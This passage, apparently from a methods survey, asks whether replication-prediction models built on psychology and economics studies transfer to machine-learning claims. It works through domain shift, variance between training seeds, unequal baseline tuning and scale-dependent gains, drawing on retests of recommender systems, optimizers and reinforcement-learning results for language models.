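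Wording is also available for every paper, but it has the weakest case for transfer. *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network on the full text of social-science papers, which average about 10,000 words. It counted a finding as replicated if the replication found a significant effect in the same direction, a label that can't be applied to a benchmark comparison without a significance test. The model may also have learned from phrases about participants and marginal significance that ML papers rarely contain, and words like "state-of-the-art" would have been uncommon in its training data.

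Their method hides most of a paper's sentences and learns which ones the prediction needs, so someone could easily check the score by running the method on ML papers and reading the sentences it keeps. If those sentences described the recruitment of annotators rather than the comparison with the baseline, the score would not deserve much trust.

### Three kinds of domain shift

Let x be the inputs from a paper and y the outcome of the retest, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor estimates P(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Three things can go wrong when researchers apply it to another field, and the number of new labels needed to fix the predictor depends on the problem.

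In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its meaning:

P_ML(x) ≠ P_psych(x), while P_ML(y | x) = P_psych(y | x)

Researchers can correct for differences in how often inputs occur in the two fields by retraining the model with each psychology study weighted by P_ML(x)/P_psych(x), where x is the study's inputs. If small samples make up 20% of the psychology studies but 60% of the ML papers, each small-sample study counts three times. The method needs ML papers but no labels for them. It fails for inputs that never occur in psychology, because there are no studies to reweight.

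In *base-rate shift*, the share of successes changes, but successes in the two fields still resemble each other, and so do failures:

P_ML(y) ≠ P_psych(y), while P_ML(x | y) = P_psych(x | y)

This repair requires only the new base rate. A random sample of 100 retested claims would estimate it to within about 10 percentage points.

In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes, so the same inputs imply a different probability of the outcome, and no single adjustment for the base rate can correct for this. Researchers then have to relearn the relation from ML labels. Even five yes-or-no inputs have 32 combinations, and estimating the success rate of each to within 14 percentage points takes about 50 labels per combination, or 1,600 in all. A model that assumes each input acts separately could be fitted with fewer labels, if that assumption holds. Hullman and colleagues note that critics of applied machine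 learning often object to treating the relation between inputs and outcomes as fixed when it isn't.

### Correcting the base rate

The odds correction described earlier follows from Bayes' rule:

P(1 | x)/P(0 | x) = [P(x | 1)/P(x | 0)] × [P(1)/P(0)]

The left side is the odds of success for a particular paper. The first term on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how common the paper's features are among successes and among failures. The last term is the prior odds, which come from the base rate.

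Suppose a predictor gives a paper a score of 0.60 and is calibrated for a field where half of claims succeed. The score corresponds to odds of 1.5 and the prior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The table applies that ratio to base rates of 0.86 and 0.33, two success rates from reproduction exercises in machine learning.

| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after multiplying by 1.5 | Corrected score |
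|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.86 | 6.14 | 9.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 (one in three) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The same paper thus scores 0.90 or 0.43 depending on the base rate, which has nothing to do with the paper's contents. Choosing the wrong base rate could easily distort the score more than any weakness in the predictor.

The correction is also right only if the likelihood ratio is still 1.5 in machine learning. Suppose the score is based on a large standardised effect, which is found in 60% of successes and 40% of failures in psychology. In machine learning, weak baselines and leaked test data also produce large margins, so perhaps 70% of failures have the feature. If the figure for successes is still 60%, the ratio is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. At a base rate of one in three, the corrected score is 0.43, which puts the paper above the average ML claim, although its true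 probability of 0.30 is below that average.

Psychology and machine learning probably have different kinds of failures. Many failed psychology findings were small effects that reached significance by chance, and such findings often have small samples and p-values close to 0.05. Variation between seeds leaves similar signs in ML papers that report enough runs. A badly tuned baseline leaves none of these signs, and if it produces a wide margin with narrow error bars, the result will look solid on every statistical input.

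### The argument from shared causes

The best reason to expect some transfer is that researchers in both fields can try many things and publish what worked. According to Hullman and colleagues, psychologists in effect search for statistical significance, while ML researchers search for a score above the state of the art. They say both groups also make choices about data after seeing results and run comparisons too small to detect the differences they care about.

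The arithmetic is similar too. A psychologist who measures ten independent outcomes, none with a real effect, has a 40% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05. An ML researcher who tries ten variants, all truly equal to the baseline, and reports the best should expect an apparent gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. In both cases the false finding tends to be modest relative to the noise, and a predictor built on p-values and effect sizes can detect that.

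Knowing how many attempts preceded a result helps in judging it, but this number is often missing from papers. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* looked at more than ten papers that used the same reading-comprehension dataset and found that most reported only their best model, without the number of experiments behind it. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* points out that competing teams with similar methods may collectively be searching for a lucky seed without meaning to, even if each team tries only a few seeds.

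When Altmejd and colleagues removed the inputs that identified a study as economics, social psychology or cognitive psychology, their model's accuracy hardly changed. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the other inputs work without information about the discipline. But the training data still included all three disciplines, with only 18 effects from the economics project before exclusions, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work on an unseen field. Altmejd and colleagues also warn that both the accuracy and the importance of each input may be specific to psychology and economics.

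How much transfers depends on the share of ML failures that come from luck and selection. Suppose a predictor ranks successes above those failures with an AUC of 0.75, about what the published models achieve on familiar studies, and does no better than chance on the rest. If a share s of the failures are of the familiar kind, the overall AUC is

0.75s + 0.50(1 − s)

If half of the failures are familiar, the overall AUC is about 0.63. It drops to about 0.58 if the unfamiliar failures look better than real successes and the predictor's AUC on them is 0.40. Nobody knows what share of failures is familiar, and these figures also assume that the predictor has all its inputs.

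The format of ML papers is another obstacle. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, argue that social science suits automation because it has standard statistical models, shared public datasets and uniform formats such as regression tables. ML also has shared datasets, but its results tables follow no common format, so a program has to work out which row is the baseline and which number supports the claim. Chakravorti, Koneru and colleagues conclude from interviews with 19 researchers in India that prediction tools must be very domain-specific to be accurate, but they did not test this.

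A prompted language model would avoid some of these problems, since it can read either kind of paper without a fixed list of inputs. Chakravorti and colleagues' 2026 overview of replication forecasting cites work in which the combined forecasts of several LLMs matched or came close to those of human crowds. In a related project, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had LLMs reanalyse the data of 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings (*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, 2026), but reanalysing a study is different from forecasting whether it will replicate. No published study seems to have given the same model, prompted or trained, both psychology and ML claims and checked its scores against retests in each field. The literature is young, though, so such a test may exist without being widely known.

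## How often is a reported gain only random variation between training runs?

A social-science predictor is probably most likely to detect ML failures caused by random variation between training runs. No published study seems to have taken a random sample of ML claims and rerun the experiments with new seeds, so nobody knows how often luck explains a reported gain. But researchers have measured the variation on many benchmarks, and it is often as large as the reported gains.

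### Where the variation comes from

Training a neural network involves many arbitrary choices. The training program starts from random weights, shuffles the examples, and may randomly alter some of them. Researchers also split the data into training and test sets and search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). A different choice at any step produces a slightly different model. Language models also vary at test time because they usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, which can change one word and then the rest of the answer.

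*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources of random variation separately on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. For each source of randomness in training, the researchers trained 200 times, changing only the random numbers for that source. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. On average, hyperparameter search caused as much variance as changing the initial weights.

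Researchers who do run several seeds often tune the hyperparameters once and then change only the initial weights. Those runs share the same settings and data split, so averaging them can't remove the error they have in common. For k runs with variance σ² and correlation ρ between runs,

variance of the average = σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

If ρ is 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below σ²/2, the same as for two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this limit in practice. Even on the task where changing only the initial weights helped most, averaging up to 100 such runs was about as precise as averaging two fully independent ones. A paper that reports ten seeds may therefore contain much less evidence than ten independent runs would.

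ML researchers can reduce sampling variation by doing more training runs, whereas psychologists have to recruit more people, yet many ML papers report only one run per method. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent repeats are uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods, where each run is expensive. It cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method. Its own experiments mostly used three seeds. For one configuration, one of the three runs diverged, meaning that training broke down, so running only that seed would have led to a very different conclusion about the method.

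### The chance that a second comparison agrees

Suppose method A beats method B by 0.5 points in one run of each, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. If another team trains both methods again, the probability that A wins again is

P(same sign) = Φ(D√n / 2σ)

where D is the observed gap, n is the number of runs per method on each occasion, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The gap between two single runs has a standard error of σ√2, or 0.85 points. The second gap has an independent error of the same size, so the two gaps differ with a standard deviation of 2σ, or 1.2. Dividing 0.5 by 1.2 gives 0.42, and Φ(0.42) is about 0.66. With five seeds per method on both occasions, the probability rises to 0.82. Reaching 97.5% would take 23 runs per method on both occasions.

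*The assessment of intrinsic credibility and a new argument for p &lt; 0.005* (Held, 2019) derives the same formula in the form Φ(t/√2), where t is the gap divided by its standard error. The derivation assumes normal errors, two independent studies with the same design, and a known variance equal in both. It also assumes a flat prior, which treats every possible true gap as equally likely before anyone sees the data and gives no probability to a gap of exactly zero.

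The flat prior is probably too generous for machine learning. If most new methods perform about as well as the baseline, a small observed gap is more likely to be luck. For example, if true gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the two probabilities drop from 0.66 to 0.55 and from 0.82 to 0.74. *How large should the next study be?* replaces the flat prior for clinical trials with a distribution estimated from the results of past trials. This could also work in machine learning if someone collected enough repeated comparisons.

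More seeds in the second study can't fully make up for weak evidence in the first. If the first team ran each method once and the second team ran each a thousand times, the flat-prior probability would still be only 0.72, because that is the probability that A is truly better given the first result. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* gives a more general formula in which both the variance and the true effect can differ between the two studies. In machine learning, different software could change the true effect. If the true gap varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the probability with five seeds falls from 0.82 to 0.77.

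### Early measurements

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, is especially sensitive to the seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves. A t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, although the groups differed only in their seeds.

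Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues reported one of them. Their experiment shows that seeds alone can produce a convincing difference, but not how often they do. The test also used scores from throughout training, and because successive scores within a run are not independent, the p-value may be too small.

In the same experiments, one algorithm's average score on a simulated walking robot was 44% higher than another's, but with five runs each the difference was not significant (p = 0.334). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) observes that none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five seeds. Some papers had also reported only their best few runs.

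Bouthillier and colleagues estimated how often this kind of luck misleads people who compare methods. On their tasks, the average published improvement was about 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation from all the sources of variation they measured. For a gap of that size between single runs, the flat-prior formula gives an 84% chance that the method that scored higher would do so again. They also simulated researchers who declare method A better than method B whenever it leads by at least 2σ. With one run per method, these researchers wrongly declared A better about 10% of the time when the methods were equal, and missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements.

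Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false positives to below 5% but raised misses to about 90%, because many real improvements are smaller than 2σ. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend measuring how often A beats B across paired runs and putting a confidence interval around that proportion. When A had to win about 75% of the time, this rule gave about 5% false positives and 30% misses.

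The share of reported gains that are luck also depends on how many new ideas work. In a simplified case, suppose every new method either equals the baseline or clearly beats it, and researchers compare single runs with the error rates above. If half the methods are real improvements, about 29% of the declared gains are false. If only one in five is real, about 62% are false. These percentages are not estimates for machine learning as a whole, because the five tasks used small models by current standards and nobody knows the true share of new ideas that work.

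### Language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from mathematics benchmarks with very few questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls word choice at test time. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper calls the spread of 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but the upper end is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because a score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points.

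Moving a model between five computing clusters also changed its average score on AIME'24 by up to 8 points. Some of that gap may be sampling noise, because each average came from a limited number of seeds.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, using ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. In the retest, its three versions scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, compared with 28.7 for the original model, and none of the gains was significant. Among the models trained this way from the smaller DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks, scoring 37.0 on AIME'24.

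Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning significantly improved several base models, and training on worked solutions helped consistently. One model trained on worked solutions scored 30.5 on AIME'24, compared with 12.3 for its baseline. Random variation may not explain all the gains that disappeared, because the original papers used different test settings, and unequal tuning can also create a false gain.

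Those seeds affect only how a finished model answers, so the retests leave out variation from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured that variation by repeating the fine-tuning of a language model with only the seed changed. The model always chose the most likely next word, so any spread came from training. The spread was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar based on the number of test questions.

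A single training seed can make one claim in a paper look stronger than it is, while another claim in the same paper holds across seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new reinforcement learning method with the standard method GRPO, using three training seeds. The new method's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt was 0.1 points lower than GRPO's with one seed, 1.0 higher with another and 0.5 lower with the third. The main experiment used the seed with the 1.0-point gain. The new method's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts was higher with every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. A predictor that gave the whole paper one score would miss the difference between these two claims.

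Some gains are far larger than the noise. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports another alternative to GRPO, with eight pairs of training runs tested on six benchmarks each. The new method won all 48 comparisons. These are not 48 independent tests, because the benchmarks share training runs, but if the methods were equal, the chance of winning even eight out of eight pairs would be only 1 in 256. The size of the gain was much less consistent than its direction, ranging from 8.9 to 17.4 points on AIME'24 for the smaller of the two models.

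The noise also depends on the amount of training data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examined whether compression affects how evenly speech models serve different groups of speakers. With 460 hours of training data, changing the seed caused more variation than changing the compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, it did so in only six. However, the variation between seeds grew between 100 and 460 hours, so more data did not always help.

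AI agents take many steps to complete a task, which gives them more chances to go off course. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at fixing software bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified. An agent's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random word choice. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good agents would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time.

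An earlier test found much less variation. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Those six scores may have been unusually close by chance. The agent solved 17.9% of the 300 tasks in an average run, and 23.9% in at least one of two runs. The difference equals the average across tasks of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. If results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs should be √(0.0595/300), or about 1.4 points.

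### What a predictor would need to read

To detect a gain that is only luck, a predictor needs the four inputs in the table and a record of what changed between runs. If a paper omits any of this information, a program can fill in some missing items more safely than others.

| Input | What to do if the paper omits it |
|---|---|
| Margin over the baseline | Subtract the scores in the results table |
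| Number of training runs | Assume one, but record that this is a guess |
| Spread between runs | Borrow a range from similar experiments |
| Test-set size | Look up the benchmark |

Test-set size allows a predictor to calculate one part of the uncertainty without any help from the paper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n independent questions marked right or wrong:

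standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error is 8.4 points for a score of 30% on 30 questions and 0.7 points for a score of 65% on 5,000 questions. This calculation underestimates the error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. For one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

When two models answer the same questions, the error in the gap between their scores is usually smaller than their separate error bars suggest, because both tend to do badly on the same questions. If their scores on individual questions correlate at 0.5, pairing the answers reduces the standard error of the gap by about 29%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Pairing requires the results for each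 question, so a predictor can't do it from two averages in a table.

The spread between training runs is harder to recover. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) pretrained ten models that differed only in their seeds and calculated the standard deviation on each benchmark. Those values could serve as a lookup table, but they may not fit a larger model or a different training method. A few repeated runs within a paper would be better. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, compares 54 ways of dividing text into units and uses repeated runs for five of them to set a threshold for all the comparisons.

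Estimates of noise made without repeated runs can be badly wrong. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of changes to small language models and first estimated the noise by assuming that most changes had no effect. Repeated runs later implied a standard error nearly six times smaller for the same one-seed design. A reported standard deviation can also be imprecise. With three runs and normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the reported value to six times it.

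When a paper does not report the spread between runs (σ), the predictor's score should reflect that uncertainty. With a flat prior, the probability that the single-run gap of 0.5 points will keep its sign is 0.80 if σ is 0.3 and 0.58 if σ is 1.2.

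## Does a gain survive a well-tuned baseline and a different compute budget?

A gain that holds up across seeds can still come from an unfair comparison. Researchers often tune their own method's hyperparameters much more thoroughly than the baseline's, so part of the reported gap comes from the extra tuning. Even a fair comparison applies only to the amount of computing power (compute) they used. With a larger model, the gap may shrink, widen or reverse.

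### The best of n trials

To tune a method, researchers train it with n different sets of hyperparameters and keep the set that scores best on validation data, which they hold back from training. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, calculate the expected best score when researchers pick the sets at random. If V is the score from one random set, the chance that all n scores are at or below v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

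E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over every possible score v, and the term in brackets is the probability that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose methods A and B are identical, and their scores across random settings are normally distributed with mean 70 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00 |
| 5 | 71.16 |
| 10 | 71.54 |
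| 50 | 72.25 |

If a researcher gives A 50 trials and B 5, A will lead by about 1.1 points on average. A will also win 91% of such comparisons, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to produce the best score and 50 of them are A's. The 91% doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed.

Running more seeds won't remove a gap that comes from the settings. To remove it, someone has to give B another 45 trials.

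Researchers can estimate the expected best score at any smaller budget from trials they have already run, so they can compare two methods at equal budgets without more training. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original formula for this estimate, from Dodge and colleagues, gives results that are too low on average. The formula in effect draws scores with replacement, so it sometimes draws the same trial twice. Suppose three trials scored 60, 64 and 70, and we want the expected best of two. The formula gives 66.9. The three pairs of different trials have best scores of 64, 70 and 70, which average 68. Tang and colleagues proved that averaging over sets of different trials in this way is unbiased. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials per method, the biased estimate ranked the wrong method higher at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

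The winner can also change with the budget when the methods really differ. Dodge and colleagues gave 50 trials each to logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a convolutional neural network to rate the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials and the network did with more, so a claim that either method is better holds only at some budgets.

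Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning went into published scores. The SciTail paper had introduced a dataset and a new model, which it compared with three others. Matching the reported scores took about 20 random trials for the new model but only 2 for the simplest baseline. More tuning raised every model well above its published score, and the order of the models changed with the tuning budget. The SciTail paper hadn't described its search, so these estimates depend on the ranges of settings that Dodge and colleagues chose.

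They derive an asymmetric rule from such cases. If a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner more trials will not overturn the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the gap may come from the method, the budget or both. Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison either, since researchers may know from experience where to find good settings for a popular method.

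### What happened when people tuned the baselines

In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, with 1,500 rounds of automated search on a standard language-modelling dataset, and found that it outperformed newer designs. Under the asymmetric rule, a new model with a smaller budget must beat that LSTM to support a claim of superiority. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim ran a fair comparison of methods in metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together. Papers had claimed large advances over several years, but they found only marginal improvements.

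The longest series of retests concerns recommender systems, which predict the items, such as books or films, a user will choose next. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce recent neural recommenders from top conferences and succeeded for about 39% of the papers. Older methods, carefully tuned, beat six of the seven models they reproduced. The seventh beat the simplest baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In an extended follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), 11 of 12 models were no better than tuned baselines.

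In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) checked whether the problem had persisted. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data step by step, and they work very well for generating images. Four papers from the SIGIR conferences of 2023 and 2024 had adapted them to recommendation. Benigni and colleagues reran the original code ten times per experiment with the published hyperparameters, and tuned 18 older methods on the same data, trying up to 50 configurations for each.

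One result shows how far reproduction and replication can diverge. A model called T-DiffRec had a reported score of 0.0565 on a dataset of Amazon book ratings. The score is higher when a user's actual choices appear nearer the top of a list of ten recommendations. The ten reruns reproduced it almost perfectly, averaging 0.0566 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. But ItemKNN, a method at least 25 years old that recommends items similar to those a user already likes, scored 0.0743 after tuning, 31% higher. The original paper had compared its models mainly with other neural networks and had not included ItemKNN.

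The statistics here would mislead a predictor trained on psychology. MF-BPR, the only older baseline in the original paper, scored just 0.0275 in the retest, even after tuning. T-DiffRec beats it by more than 100 times the standard deviation between runs, so a predictor that uses p-values and effect sizes would rate the claim as almost certain to replicate. But ItemKNN, another baseline, beats T-DiffRec by more than 100 standard deviations.

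This retest gave the baselines more tuning than the diffusion models, which reverses the original imbalance. Benigni and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search might improve the diffusion models, and conclude only that the original experiments did not support the claim of superiority. They argue that anyone proposing a method must show that it beats strong baselines. That seems a reasonable rule for judging papers, but it leaves open whether the best diffusion recommender would beat the best older method.

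The published version of the study, by Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026), covers nine algorithms. Only 25% of the reported results were fully reproducible, and well-tuned simpler baselines consistently beat the scores that the original papers reported for the diffusion models. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a newer framework for such comparisons, cites this finding and does not assume that diffusion models are superior.

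Weak baselines may persist because researchers inherit them from earlier papers. *Session-aware Recommendation* (2020) describes how researchers compare each new model only with the most recent ones, which probably never beat simpler methods. Another retest, *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025), also found that most baselines were recent neural models and only a few were older methods.

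None of these failure rates is a base rate for machine learning. Most of the studies come from one subfield, where researchers already suspected a problem, and several share authors. Recommender research also lacks a standard benchmark, so authors have unusual freedom to choose datasets and baselines.

### Reinforcement learning and a disputed starting point

In reinforcement learning for language models, the baseline is often the same model before training. Researchers still choose how to prompt it and how to read its answers, and poor choices can lower its score and inflate the gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that published evaluations used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and answer-length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). In their own tests, changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.

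Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and argued that most had under-reported the starting model's score. One of them, "Spurious Rewards", reported that training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. The paper put the model's score before this training at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, and two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be about 6 points.

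That subtraction mixes two ways of testing. A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that a better test might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, which would leave the gain at about 21 points. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally retest both models under the same conditions, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers gave too little evidence to be confident in their conclusions, but that the critique had not shown them to be wrong. Chandak and colleagues accept that the methods may have promise.

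A low baseline justifies labeling a claimed gain "unsupported," but labeling it "false" would require testing both models with the same well-chosen settings.

The choice of model matters too. The "Spurious Rewards" paper reports that random and incorrect rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses several surprising results of this kind, including the claim that training on one example can match training on a whole dataset. It attributes the divergent conclusions to differences in how well the model and the task are aligned. If so, a claim about reinforcement learning in general may hold only for one model on one kind of problem.

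### Gains that shrink with scale

Narang and colleagues showed in 2021 that improvements often fail to carry over from the setting where researchers found them. They retested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in a single codebase, and most did not meaningfully improve performance. A later study systematically varied model size, which is one way settings can differ.

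Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested the effects of both unequal tuning and scale. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and most developers of language models use AdamW. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Several of them had used the same AdamW recipe as a baseline for a model of about 100 million parameters (weights). Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in that recipe could make training up to twice as fast, which could account for an entire claimed gain.

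They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning every optimizer separately. Starting from settings like those in its original paper, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated the process until nothing improved. They measured speed as

speed-up = (training data AdamW needs) / (training data the other optimizer needs)

for both to reach the same prediction error. The models ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to be the most efficient use of compute.

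No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best speed-ups fell from 1.3–1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the faster optimizers no longer improved results on other benchmarks. With the largest amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten benchmarks and Muon, a leading alternative, averaged 66.98. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but nobody in the study trained a model that large.

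The amount of data also changed the ranking. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. The ranking of two optimizers could also flip during a single training run, so a team that stopped early might misidentify the better one.

A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently, placing one called Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update, explains much of the disagreement. Their batches contained at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with 100,000 or fewer. Each team may have chosen a batch size that suited its hardware. If this explanation is right, both teams could reproduce their own results and still disagree about which optimizer is better.

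### Gains that grow with scale

Other improvements become more valuable as compute increases. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compare methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*. If the old method needs compute C to reach some score and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. Because f depends on C, the same pair of methods can have different gains at different scales.

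Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. At a prediction error that small models could reach, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower error, which takes more compute, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the trend to the compute of 2017's leading models gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, most later changes to the Transformer, such as new activation functions, gave small gains that didn't depend on scale.

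Earlier work estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. At 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, 88% of which, on a logarithmic scale, came from two scale-dependent changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data. Their estimates for 2023 compute levels rely on long extrapolation, because frontier models that year were thousands of times bigger than any model in the experiments.

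The evidence on scale is also mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, fitted equations to the results of past models and found that changes in how performance scales with compute had contributed very little. Different teams had trained those models in different ways, so the analysis may have missed an effect that a controlled experiment can detect. The controlled experiment, however, covers only tiny models.

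*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a simple way to describe the two possibilities. It treats a model's capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute F, with slope k and height b. A new method then produces a gain of

gain = Δb + Δk · log F

If the method changes only the line's height, the gain is the same at every scale. If it also makes the slope steeper, the gain grows with compute. A method that raises the line but flattens it beats the baseline at small scales, matches it at log F = −Δb/Δk, and does worse beyond that point. The projection for Muon at 7 billion parameters is an example.

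A predictor therefore can't apply one correction to every result from a small model. Treating small-scale gains as overestimates would have worked for the optimizers but not for the Transformer. How much compute the researchers have may also matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with little compute tend to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Those algorithms may be the least likely to help at larger scales.

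### What a retest can detect

If researchers rerun a paper's code with its original settings, they repeat any unfair comparison exactly. Often they can't repeat the whole comparison. *Session-aware Recommendation* notes that authors increasingly share the code for their new models but very rarely share the code for the baselines or for tuning. The code release for T-DiffRec followed this pattern, so someone who ran it could confirm the model's score but would have to copy the baselines' scores from the paper.

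| Type of retest | Unequal tuning | Gain that depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | Repeats it | Misses it |
| Rebuild the method, copy the baseline's score | Repeats it | Misses it |
| Tune both methods at the original scale | Can detect it | Misses it |
| Tune both methods at several scales | Can detect it | Can detect it within the tested range |

A predictor trained on reruns would learn to give T-DiffRec a high score, which would be right about the reported number but wrong about the claim of superiority. Reruns can also count against a result that nearly matches the reported one. On a dataset of business reviews, a related model scored 0.0364 against a reported 0.0369, a difference of 1.4%. The reruns varied so little that this result narrowly missed the one-standard-deviation criterion used by Benigni and colleagues, who counted it as only partially reproducible.

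A failed test on a small model does not refute a claim about large ones. One example is the claim that the Chinchilla recipe divides compute between model size and data better than the older recipe by Kaplan and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes were about equally efficient in the range of compute that Kaplan's team had tested. At larger scales, the Chinchilla recipe needs several times less compute. A small retest would have found almost no difference and might have been recorded as a failure. This matters for low-budget retests, including those that coding agents run, because they usually have to shrink the experiment. Success on a small model is equally weak evidence about a large one, as the optimizer results showed.

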